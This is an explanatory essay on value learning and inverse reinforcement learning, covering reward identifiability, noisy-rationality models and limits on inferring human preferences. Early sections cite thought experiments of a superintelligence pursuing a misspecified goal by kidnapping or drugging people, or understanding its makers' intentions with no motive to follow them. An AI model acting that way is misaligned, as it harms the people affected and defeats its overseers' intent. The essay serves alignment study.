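# Whether a superintelligence could correctly infer human values from behaviour, including values people do not know they hold

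## What it would mean to infer a person's values correctly

Value learning is the proposal that an artificial intelligence should infer what people care about from evidence, chiefly their behaviour, and act on what it infers. It is an alternative to writing the machine's goals in advance. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and borrows heavily from economics and psychology. Researchers disagree about whether it could succeed even in principle, and values that a person has never expressed make the question harder to answer.

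The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting a person's attitude to outcomes they have never reacted to. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but nothing he has done shows this, because he has never found one there. Suppose a machine that runs his house detects a scorpion under his bed while he sleeps. A human housekeeper would remove it at once, and would be right to. De Font-Reaulx is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he can safely assume that the cousin cares about staying healthy and uninjured.

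The scorpion is an easy case because almost everyone would agree about it. Whether the machine should wake him, or kill the scorpion instead of carrying it outside, depends on how much he minds being woken or having an animal killed, and people differ on both.

### Why learn values instead of writing them down

The case for having a system learn human values starts from the failure of writing its goals directly. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system told to find a process that eliminates cancerous cells without harming the patient. The goal as written would allow the system to steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnap people for trials.

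Adding the missing exclusions one at a time closes individual routes but leaves the machine maximising the same quantity. Soares tries this on a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and has since admitted was flawed. Hibbard proposed training a recogniser of positive human emotion on faces, voices and body language, then building a machine that produces as much as possible of what the recogniser detects. The machine could trigger the recogniser with cheap animatronic dolls, in far greater numbers than people. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can drug them, and if the designers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

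Soares takes the general explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a goal includes only some of the variables that describe the world, a strong optimiser will often drive the others to extreme values. Hibbard's goal includes the number of happy-looking figures but not their size or moral worth, so the machine has no reason to preserve either.

A moral theory, like an ad hoc goal, may leave out things that people value. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a genie that enforces a moral theory literally and everywhere. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If told to minimise suffering, it can painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy desires, it can rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. They call these cases intuition pumps and concede that the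 cases cannot show that every theory would fail.

Both arguments rest on the claim that human values are too many and too various to derive from a short formula, and that leaving one out could destroy most of what people care about. Soares assumes this without arguing for it. The first half looks plausible, since de Font-Reaulx's own list includes burgers, free speech and the preservation of the tiger. But de Font-Reaulx argues that some structure must generate this variety, because people predict one another's attitudes so well. If he is right, values could be fairly easy to infer even if they are hopeless to write down, which would support the case for learning.

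Soares compares inferring values to recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write the rule by hand, but a system can learn it from labelled examples. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) had already defined "value learners" as agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (a scoring of outcomes), provided their designers supply an idea of what counts as evidence about it, which is a large condition. Examples can also omit things that seem too obvious to include. Soares notes that a system trained on real cases of human happiness and suffering might still conclude that anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness has great value, and build dolls that do so.

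Learning what people value would not by itself make a machine safe. Humans understand that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. In the same way, Soares argues, a machine could understand its makers' intentions and have no motive to follow them. A present-day chatbot can readily explain why a cancer cure should not involve kidnapping, which is evidence of its understanding but not much evidence of its motives. Whether a machine could infer human values correctly at all is a separate, prior question.

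### Values, preferences and rewards

In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help.

A value is something a person cares about, together with how much they care. De Font-Reaulx writes it as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. On this definition, people can value things they have never thought about. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. Vaccination then reduces her expected loss from 10 to 4, so it is worth 6 to her. In this example, she wants to avoid the flu for its own sake, which makes avoiding it a terminal value. Vaccination is an instrumental value because its worth to her comes entirely from reducing her risk of flu, so it would be worth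 nothing to her if she believed she was immune.

Her value hierarchy is the order among her values. It includes which things she wants for the sake of other things, and which value she puts first when two conflict. If the clinic's only free appointment fell during her sister's wedding and she went to the wedding, her choice would also reflect this hierarchy.

A preference carries less information than a value. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the standard account from economics, in which a preference is a function that takes the state of the person and of the world and returns a choice between options. It shows that Miriam chooses the vaccine over no vaccine, but not why. Sotala illustrates the problem with a test in which children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and receive the treats from whichever tray they did *not* point at. Three-year-olds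 often point at the five, although they understand the rule. Taken at face value, their choices show a preference for fewer treats.

Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and researchers use it to represent formally what an agent wants. A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including the many that never arise. Miriam's policy includes what she would do if the clinic were shut, or if a doctor told her that this year's vaccine was useless, so anyone watching her sees only a small part of it.

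Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the main technical approach to value learning, reverses reinforcement learning by inferring a reward function from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx warns that an IRL system might observe Miriam at the clinic and assign the reward to being vaccinated. That reward function would predict her visit, but it would also predict that she keeps coming after the doctor's warning, and it would not lead the system to protect her from the flu by any other means.

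### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much of a person's values a machine needs to infer correctly depends on its job. *What is narrow value learning?*, an essay from the alignment community, defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. In the simplest form, imitation, the system copies a human supervisor and so can do no better than the supervisor. A system that learns from the supervisor's judgements of its behaviour can do better, because people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give. Tasks range from very narrow, such as learning which food someone likes, to very general, such as learning a person's life goals well enough to help achieve them.

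The companion essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim as an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine more capable than any human can maximise it and make the world better than people could themselves. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts this with a narrower kind. An ambitious learner could go on pursuing someone's goals after that person's death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner works out, for example, that its user is trying to schedule an appointment. The two accounts of narrow learning differ somewhat, since Arbital's involves learning subgoals and instrumental values, while the essay's requires only that the resulting behaviour is what people want in the domain.

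Narrow value learning already works in some areas. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Spotify, which uses other listeners' habits to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. If it is wrong, the listener hears one bad song. He adds that the more outcomes a system can affect, the more accurate it must be, because it needs a correct picture of people's attitudes to all of them. For a superintelligence, these outcomes would include catastrophes and technologies without precedent, where there is no data on other people's responses from which to predict. The hard question is therefore whether ambitious value learning, which would have to cover such outcomes, can work.

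### Three standards of correctness

An inference about a person's values can be correct in at least three senses. It is predictively accurate if it forecasts the person's choices, and psychologically accurate if it matches what actually motivates them. It meets the standard of endorsement if the person, once informed, would accept being served according to it.

A model can predict people's choices well without explaining how they make them. Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept that it out-predicted the best specialised model of every task, but object that it proposes no mechanism of thought. They argue that it would fit data from an impossible mind just as readily, such as one whose memories became easier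 to retrieve as time passed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines one experiment, the two-step task, which measures how far people plan ahead and how far they repeat what paid off before. Centaur reproduces the human mix of the two, though it has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first move by planning. Orr and colleagues want a theory of cognition, but a system that learns values could work without one. It would need to know that Miriam goes to the clinic because of the flu, but not how her brain reaches that decision.

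An inference can also predict well and fail on both other counts. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The host is right to expect that the guest will eat those too. But the guest may have eaten on impulse, without much enjoyment, while hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In that case the host has misread why the guest ate, and has refilled a bowl that the guest wanted removed.

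Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the same situation on a media platform, in which the user has two parts. After each item, an impulsive part, "system 1", makes the user continue to the next one with probability *p*, whether or not the user wants it. A reflective part, "system 2", still wants more after each item with probability *q*. Once system 2 has had enough, the user leaves the first time system 1 doesn't make them continue. On average, the user consumes 1/(1−*q*) wanted items and *p*/(1−*p*) unwanted ones.

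Take a user with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, and a second user with the two numbers swapped:

| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

The last column assumes that a wanted item is worth 3 and that every item takes time worth 1. The numbers are invented, but under the model's rules both users have exactly the same probability distribution of session lengths. A platform can therefore forecast session lengths just as well without distinguishing between the two users. If it also reads long sessions as a sign of benefit, it will be badly wrong about the second user.

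This model is theoretical, and it assumes that system 2 represents what the person values. It also does not imply that heavy use is always a sign of a problem. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that some content is more like salad than chips, and that even a little additional data can help a platform tell which it is serving. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a compatible result with a different model. Optimising for engagement can substantially harm users, but a far-sighted platform that considers their benefit can come close to the best possible result for both engagement and user benefit.

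A machine can infer a person's values accurately without the person endorsing the result. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking because they falsely believe that it barely affects their health. A machine that infers that this person wants to smoke is right about their psychology, but the person would not want to smoke if they were better informed. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two preferences the machine should serve. Under the endorsement standard, the informed preference is the one that counts. This matches what philosophers call ideal preference theories, which hold that a person's good consists in what they would want if they knew more. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend such theories as a basis for machine ethics.

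The word "informed" is a weak point in the standard, because someone has to do the informing. Soares notes that a powerful search for arguments people would approve of in retrospect might find some that work by causing a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown. Agreement that the machine produces this way cannot count as endorsement. But distinguishing it from agreement reached through honest persuasion requires specifying what makes an argument valid, which Soares doubts anyone could do in advance.

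### What superintelligence adds

A superintelligence is commonly understood to be a machine much smarter than the smartest human. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer "machine superoptimizer", because people associate intelligence with traits such as honesty and modesty, and they mean only a machine that is very good at achieving its goals in a wide variety of environments. *What is ambitious value learning?* takes the idea to its limit by assuming the machine has unlimited computing power and data, and can place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. The assumption is wildly unrealistic, but its purpose is to remove practical difficulties, such as having to act before the learning has finished or meeting situations unlike the training data, so that any remaining obstacle is not due to a lack of data or computing power. It may also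 assume too much, since someone with different memories might be a different person with different values. A reader of the essay raised this objection, and its author replied that he had no plan to tackle the issue.

With that much data, the machine can predict the person accurately. It has their complete policy, meaning what they would do in any situation, including how they would answer any question about what they want. But the policy does not show which choices express a value and which come from impulse or false belief. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the task of recovering the goals from such a record the goal inference problem. One way to begin is to trust people's own statements about how they want their lives to go, and to treat the rest of their behaviour as possibly mistaken. This assumes that those statements are reliable, and people are sometimes wrong about what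 they want.

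## How inverse reinforcement learning works, and which values it cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a simplified model of a person acting in the world, called a Markov decision process. The model's environment consists of the states the person can be in, the actions they can take in each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor, γ. A reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step from now counts as 9. Given the environment and a reward function, a computer can work out the policy that collects the most discounted reward. IRL reverses this calculation. The observer knows the environment and the policy, and looks for the reward function.

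Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring goals from behaviour to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether watching a control system could reveal the quantity it was minimising. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s, to recover people's utility functions from their decisions. Robert Lucas stated the practical reason in 1976. When a government changes its policy, people change their behaviour, so a pattern that fitted their past behaviour stops holding. A forecaster who knows what people want can still predict how they will respond. The same reasoning applies to a machine that acts on people's behalf, since its actions will change the circumstances in which they choose.

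### From optimal behaviour to a set of rewards

Stuart Russell, who described the problem for machine learning in 1998, already saw that it has no unique answer. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit an observed policy, on the assumption that the person acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. For each state, take the action the person chooses and compare it with an alternative. Calculate the discounted reward the person could expect from taking the alternative once and then going back to their usual policy. If the person is acting optimally, no alternative can come out ahead. Each comparison yields one inequality, and in matrix form all of them together read:

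(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action *a*

Here R lists the reward of each state, P holds the transition probabilities under the person's own policy, Pₐ holds the probabilities that would apply if they took action *a* instead, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards from each state onwards.

If someone always picks tea over coffee, we can infer only that tea is worth at least as much to them as coffee. Rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee fit that behaviour, and so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. It selects the one under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty on the size of the rewards that favours functions with few nonzero rewards. Amin and Singh call this kind of rule a heuristic. It picks a reward function that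 looks convincing, but the person's behaviour fits the rejected ones equally well.

The assumption that people always act optimally is also too strict. If the tea drinker has coffee one day in four, both choices can be optimal only if the reward function values the two drinks equally. An observer would have to conclude that someone who drinks tea three times as often as coffee has no preference between them.

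### Allowing for noisy choices

Many later methods assume noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The value of an option includes its immediate reward and the future rewards it leads to. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

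Suppose someone picks tea three times and coffee once. Before seeing these choices, an observer considers two hypotheses equally likely: tea is worth 1 more than coffee to this person, or it is worth 1 less. Let β be 1. If tea is worth 1 more, the formula gives a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, for tea each time and 0.27 for coffee. The probability of the observed choices is then 0.73³ × 0.27, or about 0.105. If tea is worth 1 less, the two probabilities swap, and the result is 0.27³ × 0.73, or about 0.014. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person prefers tea is 0.105/(0.105 + 0.014), or about 0.88.

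The single coffee lowers the observer's confidence in the hypothesis, whereas under strict optimality it would have refuted it. How much the observer can conclude depends on β. With β at 0.1, the same four choices give a probability of only 0.55, because someone that erratic would often pick the worse drink. With β at 3, they give more than 0.99. An observer who does not know β cannot distinguish a weak preference followed reliably from a strong one followed erratically, however many choices they see, because the formula contains only the product of β and value. Telling errors apart from preferences is a separate problem, so for now we assume β is known.

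In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the same idea to whole courses of action, in a method called maximum-entropy IRL. When each action has a certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A route to work whose total reward is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the averages an observer has recorded, such as how many miles a driver covers on motorways. The method chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds the fewest further assumptions. The exponential formula follows from this choice. The algorithm then adjusts the rewards until the predicted averages match the recorded ones.

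Cao and colleagues point out that, where actions have uncertain results, this formula implicitly describes a myopic person, who weighs the immediate reward of each action and ignores what it leads to. Ziebart's later version (2010) describes someone who looks ahead and maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a reason why real people might behave roughly like this. Suppose one train route is direct and another is slightly faster, but only if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, while someone who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer the direct one because it has no connections to miss.

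### Different values, same behaviour

Even if an observer knows the environment, has an exactly correct behavioural model, and has watched long enough to know the person's complete policy, several reward functions can still fit what the person does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward function "partially identifiable" in this case, and find the same problem with several kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories.

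The simplest hypothesis that inverse reinforcement learning cannot rule out is a reward of zero for everything. A person with nothing to gain or lose acts optimally whatever they do, so this hypothesis fits any behaviour. Doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which actions are best. Amin and Singh call this second ambiguity representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial. In their view, whether four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 is a matter of units, like the choice between dollars and cents.

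Noisy rationality removes some of this ambiguity. A person who valued tea and coffee equally would choose each half the time, and with a known β, the frequency of tea shows how much more the person values it. If tea's share is 75% and β is 1, tea is worth about 1.1 more than coffee, though the values could be 1.1 and 0 or 101.1 and 100. Amin and Singh seem right that the units make no difference for a machine that serves one person. But a machine that had to weigh one person's comfort against another's would need a common unit, which neither person's choices would provide.

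A more serious problem is what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, in which two reward functions fit everything the observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They describe an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square marked *x*. The recorded paths could come from an agent that cares only about *x*, or from one that also has a weaker preference for another square, *y*, and passes through it whenever *y* lies on a shortest path to *x*.

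Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is a systematic way of constructing different reward functions that produce the same behaviour. Give every state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then replace the reward R for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* with:

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the person enters and subtracts the potential of the state they leave. Over a long sequence of steps these terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no later action can change. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

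For example, someone leaving work can go straight home, which is worth 5 to them, or stop at the gym first. Arriving at the gym is worth 2, and going home from there is worth 0. With γ at 0.9, the gym route is worth 2 in total, so they go straight home. If we give the gym a potential of 100 and every other state a potential of 0, arriving at the gym becomes worth 92 and leaving it for home becomes worth −100. The gym route is still worth 92 − 0.9 × 100 = 2, so they still go straight home. A person who mildly likes the gym therefore behaves the same way as someone who loves arriving there and hates leaving.

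Cao and colleagues calculated how much freedom an observer has in explaining a noisily rational policy. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, a reward function contains *n* × *k* numbers. The policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1), because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. In a world of ten states with four actions each, the observer has 30 numbers from which to find 40. The missing ten correspond to the value function, which gives, for each state, roughly the total discounted reward the person can expect from there onwards. Cao and colleagues proved that for any value function the observer chooses, exactly one reward function fits the policy. They describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. For human values, this includes telling what someone wants for its own sake from what they want because of what it leads to.

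Chance can also hide differences in values, because a choice between gambles depends only on their average value. Suppose a treatment cures an illness half the time, and the alternative has a certain result worth 4 to every patient. One patient values being cured at 10 and staying ill at 0, and another has the reverse values. The treatment is worth 5 on average to both patients, so both choose it. Adding noise to the choices does not help tell them apart, since with β at 1 both would choose the treatment 73% of the time. But if the cure rate rises to 90%, the treatment is worth 9 to the patient who wants to be well and only 1 to the patient who wants to be ill, who now prefers the alternative.

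Skalse and Abate call the change from one patient's values to the other's "S′-redistribution", where S′ stands for the resulting state. This change raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another, keeping the average reward under the observed odds the same.

The same ambiguity arises with Miriam, who values vaccination at 6 only because it lowers her risk of flu. A reward function that assigns the 6 to vaccination itself predicts the same clinic visits as long as the risks stay the same. An observer who sees her choose only under those risks cannot tell whether vaccination is a terminal or an instrumental value for her.

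### Learning in one environment and acting in another

Skalse and Abate proved that, when β is known, two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy if and only if some combination of potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. They proved the same for Ziebart's 2010 model. A perfectly optimal person's behaviour reveals much less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

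Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the machine will do with the reward function. Under noisy rationality, the ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the environment where it learned, with the same odds and discounting. In that case, every reward function that fits the person's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so a machine that settled on the wrong one would still choose the best policy for the person. A machine that wrongly inferred that a patient wanted to be ill would still recommend the treatment that works half the time. If the person is perfectly optimal, the machine can still find the best policy but may misjudge the order of the rest, which would matter if the best one became unavailable. Skalse and Abate also note that a machine that only has to imitate someone does not need the person's true preferences, as long as the ones it infers help it copy the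 person's behaviour.

This guarantee fails when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the largest difference. They prove that if the transition probabilities change at all from those the machine learned under, even in a single state, reward functions that fit the observed behaviour can differ by as much as 1. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

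One might expect a small change in the environment to cause only a small error. It can cause a large one because nothing in the observed behaviour limits the size of the hidden part of the reward function. Any two values for cure and illness that average 5 explain why a patient accepts a treatment that works half the time, however extreme those values are:

| Value of cure | Value of illness | Treatment at 50% cure rate | At 51% | At 90% |
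|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5.1 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −990 | 5 | 24.9 | 801 |
| −990 | 1,000 | 5 | −14.9 | −791 |

The certain option is still worth 4. With the milder values, both patients still choose the treatment at a 51% cure rate. With the extreme values, a rise of one percentage point is enough to make their choices differ. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect on the commuter. When γ is 0.8, the gym route is still worth 2 under the original reward function. Under the shaped one it is worth 92 − 0.8 × 100, or 12, which beats going straight home.

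Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it steps right, it lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. A reward function that assigns 1 to each of these moves makes a step right worth 1 on average, and so does one that assigns −1 to the straight move and 2 to each diagonal. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it steps, stepping right is a gain under the first function and a loss under the second.

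These worst-case results show that misleading reward functions always exist, but a sensible learner might seldom choose one. It is implausible, for example, that a patient values illness at 1,000 and a cure at −990. Skalse and Abate consider ruling out some reward functions in advance. If rewards can depend on the situation and the action but not on what follows, there is nothing to redistribute, and their theorem about changed odds no longer applies, though they warn that a learner may still go wrong. This restriction suits the patients badly, since they care about whether the treatment works. A more promising option is to favour simple reward functions, which may make the learner right with high probability if people's true reward functions are usually simple.

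Such assumptions work well for illness, because an observer knows from many other people that patients want to get better. They help less with a value that few people share or that has never affected anyone's choices. The observer may still assume something about such a value, but has little behaviour to check the assumption against.

### Watching people in several environments

The most direct remedy is to observe the same person under different conditions, as when the rise in the cure rate made it possible to tell the two patients apart. Cao and colleagues proved that observing a noisily rational person in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the whole reward function, up to an added constant. In the world of ten states and four actions, a second environment supplies another 30 facts about the same 40 unknowns. Seeing the person act under two different discount factors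 also works. The theorem assumes that the observer knows how noisy the person is and how each environment works, and that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the case of several experts who share a reward function but act in different environments. A single expert is enough if the environment changes over time and the reward function stays fixed. Both conditions are hard to meet when the experts are ordinary people, because two patients seldom have exactly the same values, and one patient's values may change between observations.

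The paper also contains a negative result for worlds with exogenous variables, which the agent's actions do not affect. The Moon, for example, rises whatever anyone does, so people's practical choices do not show how much they would mind losing it. A machine powerful enough to dismantle the Moon would need to learn how much they would mind in some other way, such as by asking.

Amin and Singh showed how an observer who can design any environment could recover an optimal agent's rewards. The observer first pairs off the states, lets the agent choose one from each pair, and repeats this with the chosen states until only the best remains. Keeping the rejected states instead finds the worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to find the point at which the agent switches. If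 the agent switches when the gamble has a 60% chance of the best state, the certain state's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's.

This takes few environments, because the observer can test many states in each one. With 1,024 states, ten environments are enough to find the best state, ten more to find the worst, and another seven to place every other state to within 1% of the range between them. But the observer has to see what the agent would do in all 1,024 states of each environment. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to imagine an observer controlling someone's surroundings so completely. The thought experiment in *What is ambitious value learning?* grants this control, since its machine can put a person in any simulated environment. With that machine and a perfectly optimal person, experimental unidentifiability is not an obstacle in principle.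 Outside a simulation, nobody could offer people real gambles between the best and the worst things that might ever happen to them.

A more realistic observer can choose only from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh tested this case with simulated agents on a grid of 100 squares, where the observer could add and remove walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the others were worth nothing. After seeing only one maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They proved that an observer who always picks the maze that will rule out the most reward functions needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

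*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies settings where changing the environment is easy but collecting demonstrations is hard. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The paper's algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward function is good enough to show which parts are most uncertain. It then requests demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain.

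They measured the error of an estimate as the most reward a machine would lose by acting on it in any of the available environments. After *n* rounds, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, and the rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward function from as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. This supports the optimistic view that a machine can learn rewards that carry over to new environments without an unmanageable amount of data.

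The result depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy for human values in general. The algorithm starts with a list of features that the expert might care about and estimates how much each one matters. If something the expert values is not represented on the list, the algorithm cannot learn it from any number of demonstrations. An engineer can probably write a good enough list for a robot that moves objects, but writing one for everything a person values would bring back much of the difficulty that value learning was supposed to avoid. The main result also assumes that the observer knows how noisy the expert is. Villin and colleagues extend it to cases where this assumption is wrong, but with an additional error. In environments unlike those available for learning, some error can remain however many demonstrations the algorithm receives.

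### When the observer does not know what the agent believes

All the IRL results above assume that the observer knows what the person expects their actions to lead to. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examined a case where the observer does not know this. The observer can see how much utility an AI system gets from each outcome, and so knows its goals, but cannot see its model of how the world works. The paper assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

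In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose results also depend on their blood pressure. The AI knows that among the patients observed so far, A leads to a good result 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. It must now treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models the AI could have, which give the same results for all the patients observed so far but different results for the new ones. In one model, A will work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A will work for 40% and B for 80%. The AI will choose A if it has the first model and B if it has the second, but its past behaviour is the same in both cases.

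Past behaviour can still help predict what an agent will do in new situations. Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one of the agent's possible decisions. The condition is generally easier to meet if the circumstances were already common in the observed data. If many of the earlier patients already had the blood pressure that the new drug produces, the observer would know more about what the AI expects. Prediction is therefore weakest for circumstances that were rare or absent in the data, including many that a superintelligence could bring about.

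With people, an observer may be unsure about both beliefs and values. Suppose a patient turns down a treatment with a 90% cure rate and takes an alternative worth 4 to them. The patient may value illness at 10 and a cure at 0, or they may value a cure at 10 and illness at 0 but wrongly believe that the treatment works only 10% of the time. In both cases the patient expects the treatment to be worth 1, so they refuse it.

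## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

Every method of inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's wants lead to choices, including mistaken ones. The results described so far mostly take this model as given, assuming that the person chooses optimally or is noisily rational with a known β. But nobody has a correct behavioural model of human beings, so an observer would have to infer one from the same behaviour used to infer what people want.

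When a novice loses a game of chess, almost anyone watching would say that she wanted to win and played badly. Her moves alone do not show this, because a player who was trying to lose could have made the same ones.

### The easy goal inference problem

In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers this problem wide open, and he expects it to be very hard even in a toy universe where the person makes only simple decisions.

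A machine that imitated the novice from this table would lose as often as she does. To do better, it has to know which of her moves were mistakes, and that information has to come from the behavioural model. The model determines which parts of her behaviour the machine discards and which it keeps. Christiano therefore considers the model of errors central to the method.

Suppose the novice tends to bring her queen out too early and turns down draws in level positions. The table lists both habits in the same way. A machine playing on her behalf should presumably drop the first habit. The second may also be a mistake, or she may just find draws boring. If the machine wrongly treats it as a mistake, it will agree to draws she does not want.

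Ordinary machine learning does not help here, because a system usually learns by adjusting its model until the predictions match the data, and two models can predict the same moves but classify different ones as mistakes. Writing the model by hand looks no easier. Christiano thinks a full account of human imperfections would be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour, because people's decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution, not from a rational agent with some random noise added. If the brain is optimising anything, he suggests, it is most likely reproductive success, which is not what people want a machine to pursue for them. He thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question is badly defined than to answer it.

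The problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes how researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%. If wrong turns are mostly random, they should average out over so many trips. Christiano doubts that the approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where a decision's consequences are not confined to one simple domain.

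### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, give this difficulty a mathematical form. They start from a way of describing people. A person has a reward function, R, and a planner, *p*, which is their name for the behavioural model. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. The observer knows the person's complete policy, π, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

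*p*(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy π if the planner produces π when given that reward function. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, a compatible planner exists, because one can choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. A person's behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function, though it does rule out planners that could not produce π from any reward function.

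That planner is absurd as a description of a human being, but it is not the only way to make an unlikely reward function fit. Each of these explanations matches every move the novice has made or would ever make:

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves | What a machine serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks a move or two ahead and overlooks threats | Play stronger moves |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly rationally | Repeat her moves |
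| Nothing | Plays the same moves whatever she wants | Anything, since no result is better than another |
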